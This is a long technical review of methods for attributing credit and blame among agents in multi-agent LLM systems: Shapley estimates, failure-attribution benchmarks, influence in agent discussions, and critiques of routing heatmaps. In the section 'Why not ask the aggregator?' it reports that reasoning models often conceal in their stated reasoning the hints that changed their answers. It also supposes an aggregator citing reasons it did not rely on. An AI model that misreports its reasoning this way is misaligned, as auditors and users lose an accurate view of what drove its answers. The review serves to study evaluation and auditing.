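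Jiang, Zhu and Zhu try to calculate Shapley values without rerunning anything. Their method, SLIC, has an LLM read the log of one run and trace each scored point in the final answer back to the statements it came from. A program then determines which groups of agents would have been enough to produce each point, and derives the Shapley values from those groups. If B supplies a fact and E uses it in the final answer, B and E split the credit equally. An agent that only rephrased the fact gets no credit if E could have used the original.

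On the 50 medical questions, SLIC's ranking had a τ of 0.814 with the exact Shapley ranking, compared with 0.575 for removal, and SLIC needed only 13.7 model calls per question. However, the researchers had designed the tested system to satisfy the method's assumptions. One recurring error was missing a second agent that could have supplied the same point, a case where removal also fails. SLIC also relies on an LLM to read the log, and the LLM can tell from it that a point in the answer matches a report, but not whether the answer depended on that report.

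In four more complex systems, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu inserted false statements into the agents' reports and measured how far the score fell. SLIC's values had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the damage from moderate or severe errors, and 0.61 with the damage from mild ones. Some agents contributed little content but could still ruin the result when their reports were corrupted, so the damage an agent can do does not reliably measure what it normally contributes.

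### Which agent caused the failure?

A related line of research studies only failed runs. An LLM reads the log of a run and has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, along with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which annotators marked both. Early results were poor. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) cite original accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for naming the step on the benchmark's two parts.

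Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of runs from hand-built systems, but the right step in only 6.9%. These runs involved 5.7 agents on average, so a random guess at the agent would be right roughly one time in five. The gap between the two rates suggests that the model often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

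Later methods did better by using more information or specialised training. *AgenTracer* created training examples by replaying failed runs with changes and inserting errors into successful ones. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs whose logs include the agents' inputs and settings as well as their outputs.

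| What the method could use (TraceElephant) | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete log and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In all three cases, the method also had access to the correct answer to the task. The complete log helped much more than the reruns, so developers have a good reason to record what each agent received.

These scores measure agreement with a rule for assigning blame. In TraceElephant, if an agent makes an error and a verifier meant to catch it doesn't, the verifier is responsible, because the system could still have recovered. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that in 58.7% of Who&When runs, a verifier or coordinator stayed silent through the decisive error but wasn't the agent blamed. Some of these runs might therefore have a different culprit under TraceElephant's rule. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent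 Systems* (2026) accepts that a failure can have more than one defensible attribution and collects several from experts.

*Who&When Pro* avoids some of this ambiguity by using deliberately created failures. Its developers replay the start of a successful run, insert an error at one step and let the run continue. They keep the case only if the final result changes from success to failure (*ReCast*, 2026). The benchmark contains 12,326 such runs, and the cause of each failure is known because the developers inserted it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes accuracy on the benchmark's single-agent runs as nearly saturated and tests only on the multi-agent ones.

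However, high scores on inserted errors can be misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that looks at one step at a time, so it can't check whether a step contradicts an earlier one. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, it found the inserted error every time because it could recognize the error from its wording. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors and Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2%. The logs also contained no reasoning after the error, and LLMs trained on these labels learned to rely on its absence. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

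The choice of score also affects how methods compare. On Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents can be at fault, blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. If only a completely correct list counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check 596 failures of a single customer-service agent that uses software tools. Only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable. Under the usual convention, the point where it gave up is then labeled as the decisive step, so always choosing the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. A multi-agent system can also fail because no agent did what was needed, and it is then unclear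 which agent's report a developer should replace.

### Influence in a discussion

In some systems, the agents discuss a question over several rounds, and their influence depends on who persuades whom. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, estimate this influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which comes from research on how opinions spread among people. Each agent i starts with a belief sᵢ, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. In each round, the agent combines its first belief, its current belief bᵢ and the current beliefs of the others:

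new bᵢ = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) × [αᵢbᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) × (sum over other agents j of wᵢⱼbⱼ)]

γᵢ is the agent's stubbornness, or attachment to its first belief. αᵢ determines how much of its current belief it keeps, and wᵢⱼ how much attention it pays to agent j. Under mild conditions, the beliefs settle, and their average is a weighted sum of the first beliefs:

final belief = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + πₙsₙ

The influence weights π sum to one and follow from the other parameters. Suppose one agent has a stubbornness of 0.8, the other has 0.2, and α is zero for both. Their influence weights are then 0.86 and 0.14. If the stubborn agent initially gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 20%, their final average is 80%.

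Bause and colleagues had five agents discuss 700 multiple-choice questions for five rounds. All five agents in a discussion used the same language model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models, but some prompts gave them different roles, such as doctor or careless student. The agents stated their probabilities in every round, and the researchers fitted the parameters separately for each question. The fitted model reproduced the stated probabilities with a mean squared error of about 0.002, or a typical error of 4 percentage points.

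A few agents usually dominated, and which ones varied between questions. Bause and colleagues therefore compare the discussion to a mixture-of-experts model, with the influence weights as its routing weights. Agents had more influence if they were stubborn or were more confident than the others. The researchers could predict the most influential agent with about 90% accuracy from measures such as these. Competence, measured as the probability an agent initially gave the correct answer, had a weaker relationship with influence.

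The equations fit well, but that doesn't prove the weights measure causal influence. With five agents, the model has 25 free parameters per question, so some variation between questions could come from fitting noise in a short discussion. If all the agents start with the same belief, any set of weights gives the same final belief, so the data can't show which set is right. Two agents may also change their minds for the same reason without persuading each other.

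The accuracy results provide mixed support for weights that depend on the question. Bause and colleagues compared the discussion with a weighted average of the agents' first beliefs, with the same parameters for every question. The discussion was more accurate in 17 of 36 combinations of dataset, prompt and model, less accurate in 15 and equal in four. It was more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, but in only one on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Many of the differences were small compared with the reported uncertainty.

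The researchers didn't test the weights directly by removing an agent or replacing its first message. If an agent has an influence weight of 0.6 and replacing its first message lowers its initial probability for an answer by 20 percentage points, the group's final probability should fall by 12 points. This prediction assumes that the weights stay the same, but the study suggests that they depend on the agents' initial beliefs. A fair test would have to start with small changes to those beliefs.

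### Why not ask the aggregator?

An aggregator LLM can list the reports it used with almost no extra computation, but the list may be incomplete or wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its visible reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may differ, but an auditor can't assume that they always disclose what influenced them.

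An aggregator could similarly adopt the law agent's conclusion and justify it with its own argument, or cite a report it didn't need. The researchers detected the omissions by comparing answers with and without the hint, which is the same kind of intervention as replacing a report. Written reasons can suggest which report to replace first, but it has to be replaced to find out whether the answer depended on it.

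## What can a routing heatmap show, and what does it leave out?

A routing heatmap is a grid of agents against inputs or groups of inputs, with each cell coloured by the agent's routing weight or the number of times it ran. In their paper on the sarcasm detector Commander-GPT, Zhang and colleagues call such a map "direct evidence" that the system integrates its sources selectively, which they say supports its transparency. The paper also reports how often each agent ran and how much accuracy fell without it, so readers can check whether the agents that ran most often also mattered most.

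### From a yes-or-no verdict to a coloured cell

Commander-GPT judges whether a social media post with a picture is sarcastic. Its six agents examine the context, the sentiment, rhetorical devices, the image as a whole, facial expressions and any text in the image. A commander serves as the router and aggregator, choosing the agents and using their reports to reach a verdict. Zhang and colleagues tried a small trained network as commander, four smaller language models such as DeepSeek-VL, and two large ones, Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. In the journal version, they report that the system improved F1 over the best earlier systems by an average of 4.4% on the MMSD benchmark and 8.5% on its revised version, MMSD 2.0. In the June 2025 preprint, the figure for MMSD 2.0 was 11.7%.

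The trained router learned from about 5,000 yes-or-no answers by GPT-4o on whether an input needed a particular analysis, not on whether the analysis would lead to a correct verdict. A threshold on the router's scores then turns each agent on or off. The commander's prompt includes the active agents' reports but not the scores.

It is unclear what the colours in the published map measure. The text describes normalised weights, but according to the caption the map shows agent counts. When a language model does the routing in Commander-GPT, it outputs only 0 or 1 for each agent, so there is no degree of relevance to display. Normalising these outputs can create differences that are absent from the router's output. If two agents run on one post and all six run on another, each active agent gets a weight of 0.5 on the first and 0.17 on the second. A sentiment agent that ran on both would look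 three times as important on the first post, although the router gave it a 1 both times.

### Agents that run often and agents that matter

The router used three of the six agents, those for context, sentiment and image summary, on all 2,409 posts in the MMSD 2.0 test set. It was selective about only the other three, using the rhetoric agent on 1,479 posts (61%), the face agent on 1,285 (53%) and the scene-text agent, which reads the writing in the image, on 935 (39%).

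With GPT-4o as commander, the complete system has an F1 of 76.5. Removing the scene-text agent lowers it the most, to 73.2, even though that agent ran least often. Removing the sentiment agent, which ran on every post, lowers it the least, to 74.3.

The other agents follow much the same pattern. The three that ran on every post caused the three smallest losses. The rank correlation between calls and losses, calculated from the paper's tables, is about −0.88, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Because those three agents tied in number of calls, the correlation could not have been lower than −0.94.

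With DeepSeek-VL as commander, the same three agents caused the three largest losses, and the correlation is about +0.88. With MiniCPM-V2, another of the smaller models, the correlation is about −0.65. The same call counts would therefore be a good guide to the agents' importance under DeepSeek-VL but a misleading one under two other commanders.

These correlations are weak evidence about any particular commander. With only six agents, random losses would produce a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the losses with GPT-4o differ by at most 1.1 points. If the version without scene text and the version without sentiment differed in correctness on 10% of the posts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.64 points, and the uncertainty in F1 would probably be similar.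 Even the gap between the largest and smallest losses could then be due to chance. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) makes a similar point about routers that choose one model per question, arguing that a small gain doesn't show that routing helped, because results vary between runs.

The paper also doesn't state which commander made the counted calls. If GPT-4o made them, comparing them with DeepSeek-VL's losses mixes two systems that may have called the agents in different proportions.

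Even if the negative correlation is real, it doesn't mean that the router chose badly. When removing an agent changes nothing on the inputs where it didn't run, its effect on accuracy has two factors:

loss over the dataset = share of inputs on which the agent ran × average loss on those inputs

The scene-text agent ran on 39% of the posts, so its loss of 3.3 points implies an average loss of about 8.5 points on those posts. The sentiment agent's loss of 2.2 points is spread over every post. This comparison is rough, because F1 doesn't add up across inputs as accuracy does. One simple explanation is that many pictures contain no writing, so a good router would leave the scene-text agent off for them, but when there is writing, it may contain the joke. A heatmap of call counts shows how often an agent ran, but not how much it helped when it did.

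### What call counts are good for

Call counts can support several useful claims about the router. Commander-GPT made 10,926 agent calls, or about 4.5 per post. Running all six agents on every post would have taken 14,454 calls, so routing reduced the number of calls by 24%. We can calculate this reduction without knowing how the commander used the agents' reports.

The number of calls is a poor measure of cost if some agents are much more expensive than others. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), a comparison of four open-source routers, includes a cascade, which can call several models for one task. The cascade averaged between 1.3 and 2.6 calls per task, depending on the benchmark, but its success rate per dollar fell from roughly 900 to about 1.6 as more work went to the expensive models. A cost heatmap should therefore weight each call by its price.

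Call counts can also reveal a router that hardly makes any choices. Aurelio, another router in the same comparison, uses a mid-priced model by default and switched away from it on only a handful of tasks. Its respectable success rates, 0.683 on RouterBench and 0.811 on BFCL, were exactly the same as those of a policy that always uses the mid-priced model. A heatmap of Aurelio's calls would show a single bright column, from which a developer could immediately see that the router was contributing almost nothing.

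This kind of concentration on one option is called *routing collapse*. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers that chose among several models when one small model, E2B, was the right choice for 79.3% of questions. The routers learned to pick E2B almost every time. A router trained on shuffled labels, which contain no information about the questions, behaved exactly the same way and was also right 79.3% of the time.

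A more varied heatmap doesn't necessarily mean better routing. When the researchers tried to fix the collapse by making rarer choices count for more in training, the router began to recognise some of the questions that needed another model, between 9% and 55% of them depending on the model. But its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%, about half that of the collapsed router, even though its heatmap would look much more selective.

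Collapse can also depend on the budget. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that some routers that predict a performance score for each model choose the most expensive one more often as the budget rises, even when a cheaper one would be enough. A heatmap drawn at a single budget might not show this, but a developer could detect it by drawing heatmaps at several budgets.

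Heatmaps from different months can reveal drift, a gradual change in which agents run. The survey lists two likely causes of trouble: users start asking different kinds of questions, or the developer changes the available models while the router still relies on what it learned about the old ones. A change in the map doesn't show which one happened. Running a stored set of old questions through the router again would help. If the router makes the same choices as before, the users' questions have probably changed.

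A stable heatmap does not prove that the router works well, however. The collapsed router was right 78.7% of the time on questions like those in its training data but only 39.2% of the time on medical questions. Among the errors counted, it sent 621 questions to the small model when they needed a stronger one, and made the opposite mistake once. Its heatmap would probably have looked much the same for the medical questions as for the familiar ones.

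Finally, an odd cell can help an engineer find a routing error, such as the face agent being off for a post with a large photograph of a face.

Claims about why the router behaves as it does need more care. In *Router-R1* (2025), a language model decides, while working on a question, whether to call other models. It made significantly more calls on benchmarks with multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. *Router-R1* concludes that the router can judge task difficulty. But a multi-hop question can require several calls even if each fact is easy to find, so the router may be responding to the number of facts. Comparing easy and hard questions with the same number of facts would distinguish between the two explanations.

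### What the cells leave out

As in the tenancy example, a bright cell doesn't show whether the commander used the agent's report, whether another agent had supplied the same information, or whether the report counted for or against the verdict.

A heatmap with one cell per agent doesn't show how the agents' outputs interact. Suppose a sarcastic post reads "Perfect day for a picnic" above a picture of a flooded park. The sentiment agent labels the words positive, and the image-summary agent describes a flood. Only the contrast between the two outputs indicates sarcasm, so the heatmap leaves out the most important part of the explanation. Adding cells for pairs of agents wouldn't solve this if they only recorded that both agents ran, because both also run on sincere posts. In Commander-GPT, for example, the two ran together on all 2,409 posts.

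### How scales, averages and samples change the picture

The same call counts can produce very different heatmaps. For each agent in Commander-GPT, the table shows its share of all calls and its colour strength on two possible scales.

| Agent | Calls | Scale from 0 to 2,409 | Scale from 935 to 2,409 | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 2,409 | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Sentiment | 2,409 | 100% | 100% | 22% |
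| Image summary | 2,409 | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Rhetoric | 1,479 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Face | 1,285 | 53% | 24% | 12% |
| Scene text | 935 | 39% | 0% | 9% |

When the colour scale runs from the lowest value, 935, to the highest, 2,409, the scene-text agent's cell is blank, and a reader could easily think the agent never ran. Showing each agent's share of all calls instead makes the sentiment agent look as if it ran on only a fifth of the posts, when it ran on all of them.

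A single extreme value in a heatmap can hide the differences between the other values. Suppose a fault makes one agent repeat its work until the log contains 48,180 calls. If the colour scale runs from 0 to that number, an agent with 2,409 calls has a colour strength of 5% and one with 935 has 2%, so the two look almost identical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same problem with maps of image classifiers, where outliers can make everything seem about equally important.

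Scaling each row separately causes a different error. If the highest score is 0.95 for one post and 0.30 for another, the cells with those scores look equally bright. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one fixed scale for a whole set of maps. To limit the effect of outliers, it sets the top of the scale at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the data exceed. For routing weights between 0 and 1, the simplest solution is to run the scale from 0 to 1 and mark the threshold on it.

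Averaging routing weights also discards information. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) presents software for building and inspecting mixture-of-experts models. The software's heatmap shows each expert's routing weights averaged over the layers. *MixtureKit* calls this average the expert's "aggregated contribution", although the formula doesn't include the expert's output. An expert with a weight of 0.9 in half of the layers and 0.1 in the other half gets the same average as one with 0.5 in every layer.

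The software also colours each token by its dominant expert. The paper defines the dominant expert in one place as the one that wins in the most layers, and in another as the one with the highest average weight. These definitions can pick different experts. If expert A has weights of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 in three layers and expert B has 0.49, 0.49 and 0.95, A wins in two of the three layers, but B has the higher average, 0.64 to 0.36. The token's colour depends on which definition the software uses. Chamma and colleagues say that the tool has been valuable for finding underused experts and routing collapse. It suits both tasks because they concern where the router sends tokens, and the user can also look at individual layers.

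A heatmap also depends on when the routing is recorded. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. While the model was processing its input, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated exactly the same experts in the later layers. The patterns diverged once the model began generating text. Removing most of the experts in the last two layers barely affected the model's predictions of prompt text, but it had a large effect on its predictions of generated answers. A heatmap recorded during input processing would have made those experts look dispensable. In a system whose agents take turns, a heatmap of the first turn could be just as misleading if every run starts with the same planning agent.

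Authors must also choose which inputs to display. How important the scene-text agent looks depends on how many of the chosen posts have writing in the picture. Random selection avoids this bias but can miss rarely used agents. If an agent runs on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 50 will miss it 61% of the time. A heatmap of a few examples should therefore come with counts for the whole dataset, and its caption should explain how the authors picked the examples.

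The order of the rows can also influence how readers interpret a heatmap. A router that uses a fixed table to assign one model to each task type will produce neat blocks when the rows are sorted by type, and readers can mistake these for careful judgement about each input. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* examined 294 questions and found 29 that the best single model consistently got wrong and another model consistently got right. A fixed table of this kind corrected 21 of them. The table that the researchers adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33 per run, compared with 245 for $7.69 with the best single model. Finding out whether a router responds to more than task type requires comparing how it routes inputs of the same type.

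### How people read heatmaps

The best evidence on how people use heatmaps comes from studies of saliency maps for image classifiers. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) randomly assigned 180 participants without a background in machine learning to nine groups and asked them to study a network that identifies birds. Five groups saw heatmaps made with different methods, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the network's predictions.

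The researchers measured trust by how well participants could judge when the network would be right. Justified positive trust was the share of the network's correct answers that a participant had expected to be correct, and justified negative trust was the share of its mistakes that a participant had expected. Reliance combined the two. The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any of the three measures. Two of the other methods did significantly better than the heatmaps. One showed how much a concept such as stripes mattered, and the other showed what would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

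Participants also rated the heatmaps less useful, at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the alternatives. In another test, they compared the reliability of three networks on images that all three had classified correctly. They recognised the more reliable networks no better with the heatmaps than with no explanation.

The paper's title is broader than its findings. The study tested whether heatmaps helped people understand a network, not whether the maps were faithful. Akula and Zhu chose image classification because earlier research had found that the highlighted areas matched what was important to the network. Most of the methods they call attention maps don't display attention weights. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The paper also doesn't include the trust and reliance scores.

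*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps. The heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but more often made no difference, and sometimes made it worse. They were most useful for tasks about the AI itself, such as noticing that it relied on the wrong part of an image, and rarely helped people classify images. Many of the studies had weaknesses, and almost half didn't report a statistical analysis.

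Distorting the heatmaps usually had little effect on performance. In one experiment, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another, well-placed highlights led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. A heatmap can therefore make an answer more persuasive without helping anyone check it. Müller also found that people often reported more trust in an AI when they saw heatmaps, even if their performance didn't improve. This is compatible with Akula and Zhu, who measured whether people could predict the network's successes and failures rather than how much they said they trusted it.

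*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows how strongly appearance affects such ratings. It compared heatmaps from an ordinary network with those from two networks whose training made the maps cleaner. The average trust rating rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.08 and 3.14 for the others, and ratings of whether the explanation was sufficient rose from 2.08 to 2.99 and 3.33. Participants called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the cleanest ones because they matched the object better. These are judgements of plausibility and don't show that the participants could predict the networks' mistakes.

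None of these studies used routing heatmaps. Routing heatmaps are easier to read in one way, because a column labelled "sentiment" needs less interpretation than a patch of pixels, but the label may also encourage readers to invent a story about what the agent contributed. Image heatmaps show which parts of an image a network used but not what it recognised there. In every study in Müller's review that added this information, people did better than with the heatmap alone. Similarly, a routing heatmap shows which agent ran but not what it reported. A developer could let readers click on a cell to open the agent's report, although they would still not know whether the commander had relied on it.

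### A caption that matches the data

The caption of a routing heatmap should name the router and the dataset, explain what the colours measure and give the ends of the scale. If the map shows scores, the caption should also state the threshold, so that readers can work out which agents ran. For Commander-GPT's call counts, assuming that GPT-4o did the routing, an accurate caption would be:

The heatmap shows how many of the 2,409 posts in the MMSD 2.0 test set each agent ran on. GPT-4o chose the agents. The colour scale runs from 0 to 2,409 calls. The counts do not show whether the commander used an agent's report or whether the report improved the commander's verdict.

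## Do routing weights track contribution in the systems studied so far?

Commander-GPT's call counts matched the measured losses with one commander but moved in the opposite direction with another, so its results are inconclusive. Three other papers from 2026 compare routing weights with some measure of influence. A study of LLM agents found a weak relationship, a study of image encoders found mixed results, and a study of agents in simulated games found close agreement. Of these three, only the image encoder study measured how each component affects the accuracy of the final output.

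### Ten language models and a trained router

Ghosh and colleagues developed a method called INFORM to examine their router, which applies the attention formula between agents. For each question, the router picks one of ten LLMs, each with about 8 billion parameters, to start. The next LLM reads the response and can correct, extend or finish it, and the last one gives the final answer. The researchers used three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

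The agents have no assigned roles. Each runs LLaMA 3.1, Qwen3 or a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and they differ only in which model they run and how randomly it generates text.

The router computes a grid C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the probability of passing from agent i to agent j. Each row sums to 1. Ghosh and colleagues add up the probabilities that point to an agent and call the result its incoming routing mass:

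uⱼ = sum of Cᵢⱼ over all other agents i

Suppose agent A passes to B with probability 0.7 and to C with 0.3, B passes to A with 0.4 and to C with 0.6, and C passes to A with 0.2 and to B with 0.8. The incoming probabilities sum to 0.6 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.9 for C, so B is the hub.

The paper treats incoming mass as a measure of how often the router selects an agent, but the two can differ because the sum counts every sender equally, including those that rarely run. Even if the system almost never uses C, B still gets 0.8 of its incoming mass from C.

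The second measure is the gradient of the router's choice with respect to hᵢ, the vector that represents agent i's output:

importance of agent i = length of the gradient of log P(agent i | question) with respect to hᵢ

The researchers average this over steps and questions. They call it "intrinsic importance" and contrast it with the "relational importance" that incoming mass measures. A large gradient means the router's choice depends on what the agent wrote. With a small gradient, the router would probably have made the same choice if the agent had written something slightly different.

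### A weak correlation, or too few agents to tell

Ghosh and colleagues ranked the ten agents by each measure and compared the rankings after each of five training epochs (passes through the training data). The table summarises the fifteen rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest | Average | After the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| MMLU | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
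| HumanEval | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Only the highest value, for MMLU after the second epoch, was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043). With fifteen independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is 54%. The researchers conclude that routing frequency is not "a stable or reliable proxy for causal expert importance".

The data are better evidence that routing weights don't reliably track contribution than that the two are unrelated. With ten agents, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and a test of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 30% of the time. The final correlation for GSM8K, 0.43, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between roughly −0.3 and 0.84.

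All fifteen correlations are also positive, but they are far from independent, because the five values for each benchmark come from the same agents at successive stages of training. If the measures were unrelated, the probability of all the correlations being positive would be 1 in 8 counting each benchmark once, compared with about 1 in 33,000 for fifteen independent correlations. At most, one can conclude that agents with more incoming mass may also tend to have larger gradients.

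The low values are probably not due mainly to noise in the gradient measure. When the researchers replaced the network that encodes the agents' outputs, the new gradient ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the original. The correlation was 0.84 when they instead changed how that network condenses a text into a single vector. Two versions of the gradient ranking therefore agree with each other much better than either would be expected to agree with incoming mass.

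The formulas themselves also affect the correlation. The router's score for agent i, before the conversion into a probability, is

scoreᵢ = fit with the question + learned quality + ½ × sum over j of (Cᵢⱼ + Cⱼᵢ) − penalty for long sequences

Because row i sums to 1, the Cᵢⱼ terms add the same ½ to every agent's score. Agents therefore differ in this part of the formula only through the Cⱼᵢ terms, which sum to the agent's incoming mass plus its probability of passing to itself. This means the researchers compare incoming mass with the gradient of a decision that is partly computed from incoming mass. A softmax weight w changes at a rate proportional to w(1 − w), so an agent with almost no incoming mass also gets almost no gradient through this term, which raises the correlation.

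Another effect lowers the gradient for agents that the router is likely to choose. The gradient of log P contains the factor 1 − P, which is 0.8 when the router chooses an agent with a probability of 0.2, but only 0.05 when the probability is 0.95. An agent chosen with near certainty therefore has a small gradient, even if its output is the reason for that certainty. On HumanEval, no agent's average probability of going first exceeded 0.36, so the effect may be modest there, although an average can include many near-certain choices. A low gradient for a popular agent is not good evidence that the agent's content has no effect on the router's choice.

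### Identical agents with different weights

Three of the ten agents (1, 7 and 10) use the same model at the same near-zero temperature. At that temperature, a model almost always chooses its most likely next token, so the three agents should write nearly identical responses. On HumanEval, their average probabilities of going first were as follows:

| Training epoch | Agent 1 | Agent 7 | Agent 10 |
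|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.044 |

After the fourth epoch, agent 10 had about five times the weight of agent 7. The two are copies of the same agent, so the gap can't reflect a difference in what they do. The router learns a separate quality term for each position in its list of agents, so copies can start with different scores and drift further apart. By the last epoch the three copies had similar weights, which suggests that enough training can remove the difference. Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss these duplicates.

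The duplicates also complicate any comparison with a removal test. Each copy's removal loss would be close to zero, although the three together have a weight of 0.16. They also reduce the number of separate agents in the correlations from ten to eight. (The appendix also gives a single temperature for each model family, which contradicts its own list and would leave only three distinct agents.)

### Removing the agent that matters most to the router

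In a more direct test, Ghosh and colleagues removed one agent and measured how much the routing among the others changed. They did this for the agent with the largest gradient and, separately, for the agent with the most incoming mass. They measured the change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = sum over outcomes of p × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities of an outcome in the two distributions. D is 0 if the distributions are identical. For example, a change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 gives a D of 0.51. The table shows the averages over the five epochs.

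| Benchmark | Without the agent with the largest gradient | Without the most-routed agent | p (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.38 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| MMLU | 2.37 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| HumanEval | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The GSM8K results support the researchers' view, since removing the most-routed agent hardly changed the routing, while removing the agent with the largest gradient changed it a lot. The HumanEval results were the reverse, so incoming mass better indicated which agent the routing depended on. The MMLU results are inconclusive, partly because the effect of removing the most-routed agent varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation (1.76) larger than its mean.

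The p-values need some caution because the t-test assumes five independent measurements, but the epochs are successive stages of a single training run. The researchers also used the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the order of the differences, and got p = 0.0625 for both GSM8K and HumanEval. This is the lowest p-value the test can produce with five pairs, so the differences had the same direction in every epoch, but the test could not have reached significance.

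According to the paper's abstract, removing intrinsically important agents disrupts the system disproportionately compared with removing frequently used ones, but this fits only one of the three benchmarks well. The more careful description in the appendix is that the difference depends on the task.

### Influence on the routing is not influence on the answer

Both the gradient and the KL divergence measure effects on the router. In the tenancy example, the search agent might strongly influence the routing by mentioning a statute in its opening words, which leads the router to call the law agent. But if the law agent would have supplied the three-month limit anyway, the search agent contributed nothing to the answer. An agent can also contribute to the answer without influencing the routing, as when the last agent's message corrects a mistake after all the routing decisions have been made.

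Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect influence on routing, not the correctness or quality of an agent's output, and that their method doesn't establish causes in the formal sense. An early version of the paper had "causal importance" in its title, which a later version changed to "intrinsic importance". The later title makes a weaker claim and fits the experiments better, but "intrinsic" is a strange word for a quantity that depends on the router, the question and the other agents.

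They also note that removing an important agent doesn't always reduce accuracy much, since other agents can take over its work. The paper doesn't report a comparison of accuracy with and without the most-routed agent, so readers can't tell whether that agent was dispensable for the answers or only for the routing.

The paper's accuracy results concern whole parts of the router. Replacing the learned grid with equal probabilities lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, most of all on MMLU. Routing with the learned grid alone worked well on GSM8K but worse on MMLU and HumanEval, where the router also needed its separate scores for each question. These results show that the learned probabilities help the system choose agents, but not that an agent with twice the probability contributed twice as much to an answer, or even that it contributed more.

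A second experiment used a cascade, which asks one model after another until one is confident enough for the system to stop. The three models were LLaMA 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and Mistral with 7 billion, and the questions came from all three benchmarks. Here routing frequency is the share of questions on which the cascade stops at a given model. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with the sensitivity of the stopping decision to the model's uncertainty:

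importance of model i = average of |change in the probability of stopping at i / change in the model's uncertainty|

The first model accounted for most of the stops, but a later one had the highest importance. Another test skipped each model in turn and measured how the distribution of stopping points changed. Skipping one model caused only a minor disruption, even though its sensitivity was similar to another's. The gradient therefore failed to predict the effect of removal here, as it did on HumanEval.

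The cascade stops most often at the first model because it always queries that model first, and a later model can stop the process only if the earlier ones didn't. A heatmap of stopping points would therefore mainly show the order the developer chose. The experiment measured where the cascade stopped, not whether its answers were right.

INFORM supports a narrower claim than its headline. In this system, the agents with the most incoming mass were not reliably the ones the router's decisions depended on. The paper does not establish whether those agents contributed most to the answers.

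### Fewer calls with the same accuracy

One comparison in the same paper, which uses agents with software jobs, is more favorable to routing weights. MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, runs an engineer, a tester, an architect, a product manager and a project manager on every task. Ghosh and colleagues gave their router the same five roles and let it choose which ones to use on HumanEval.

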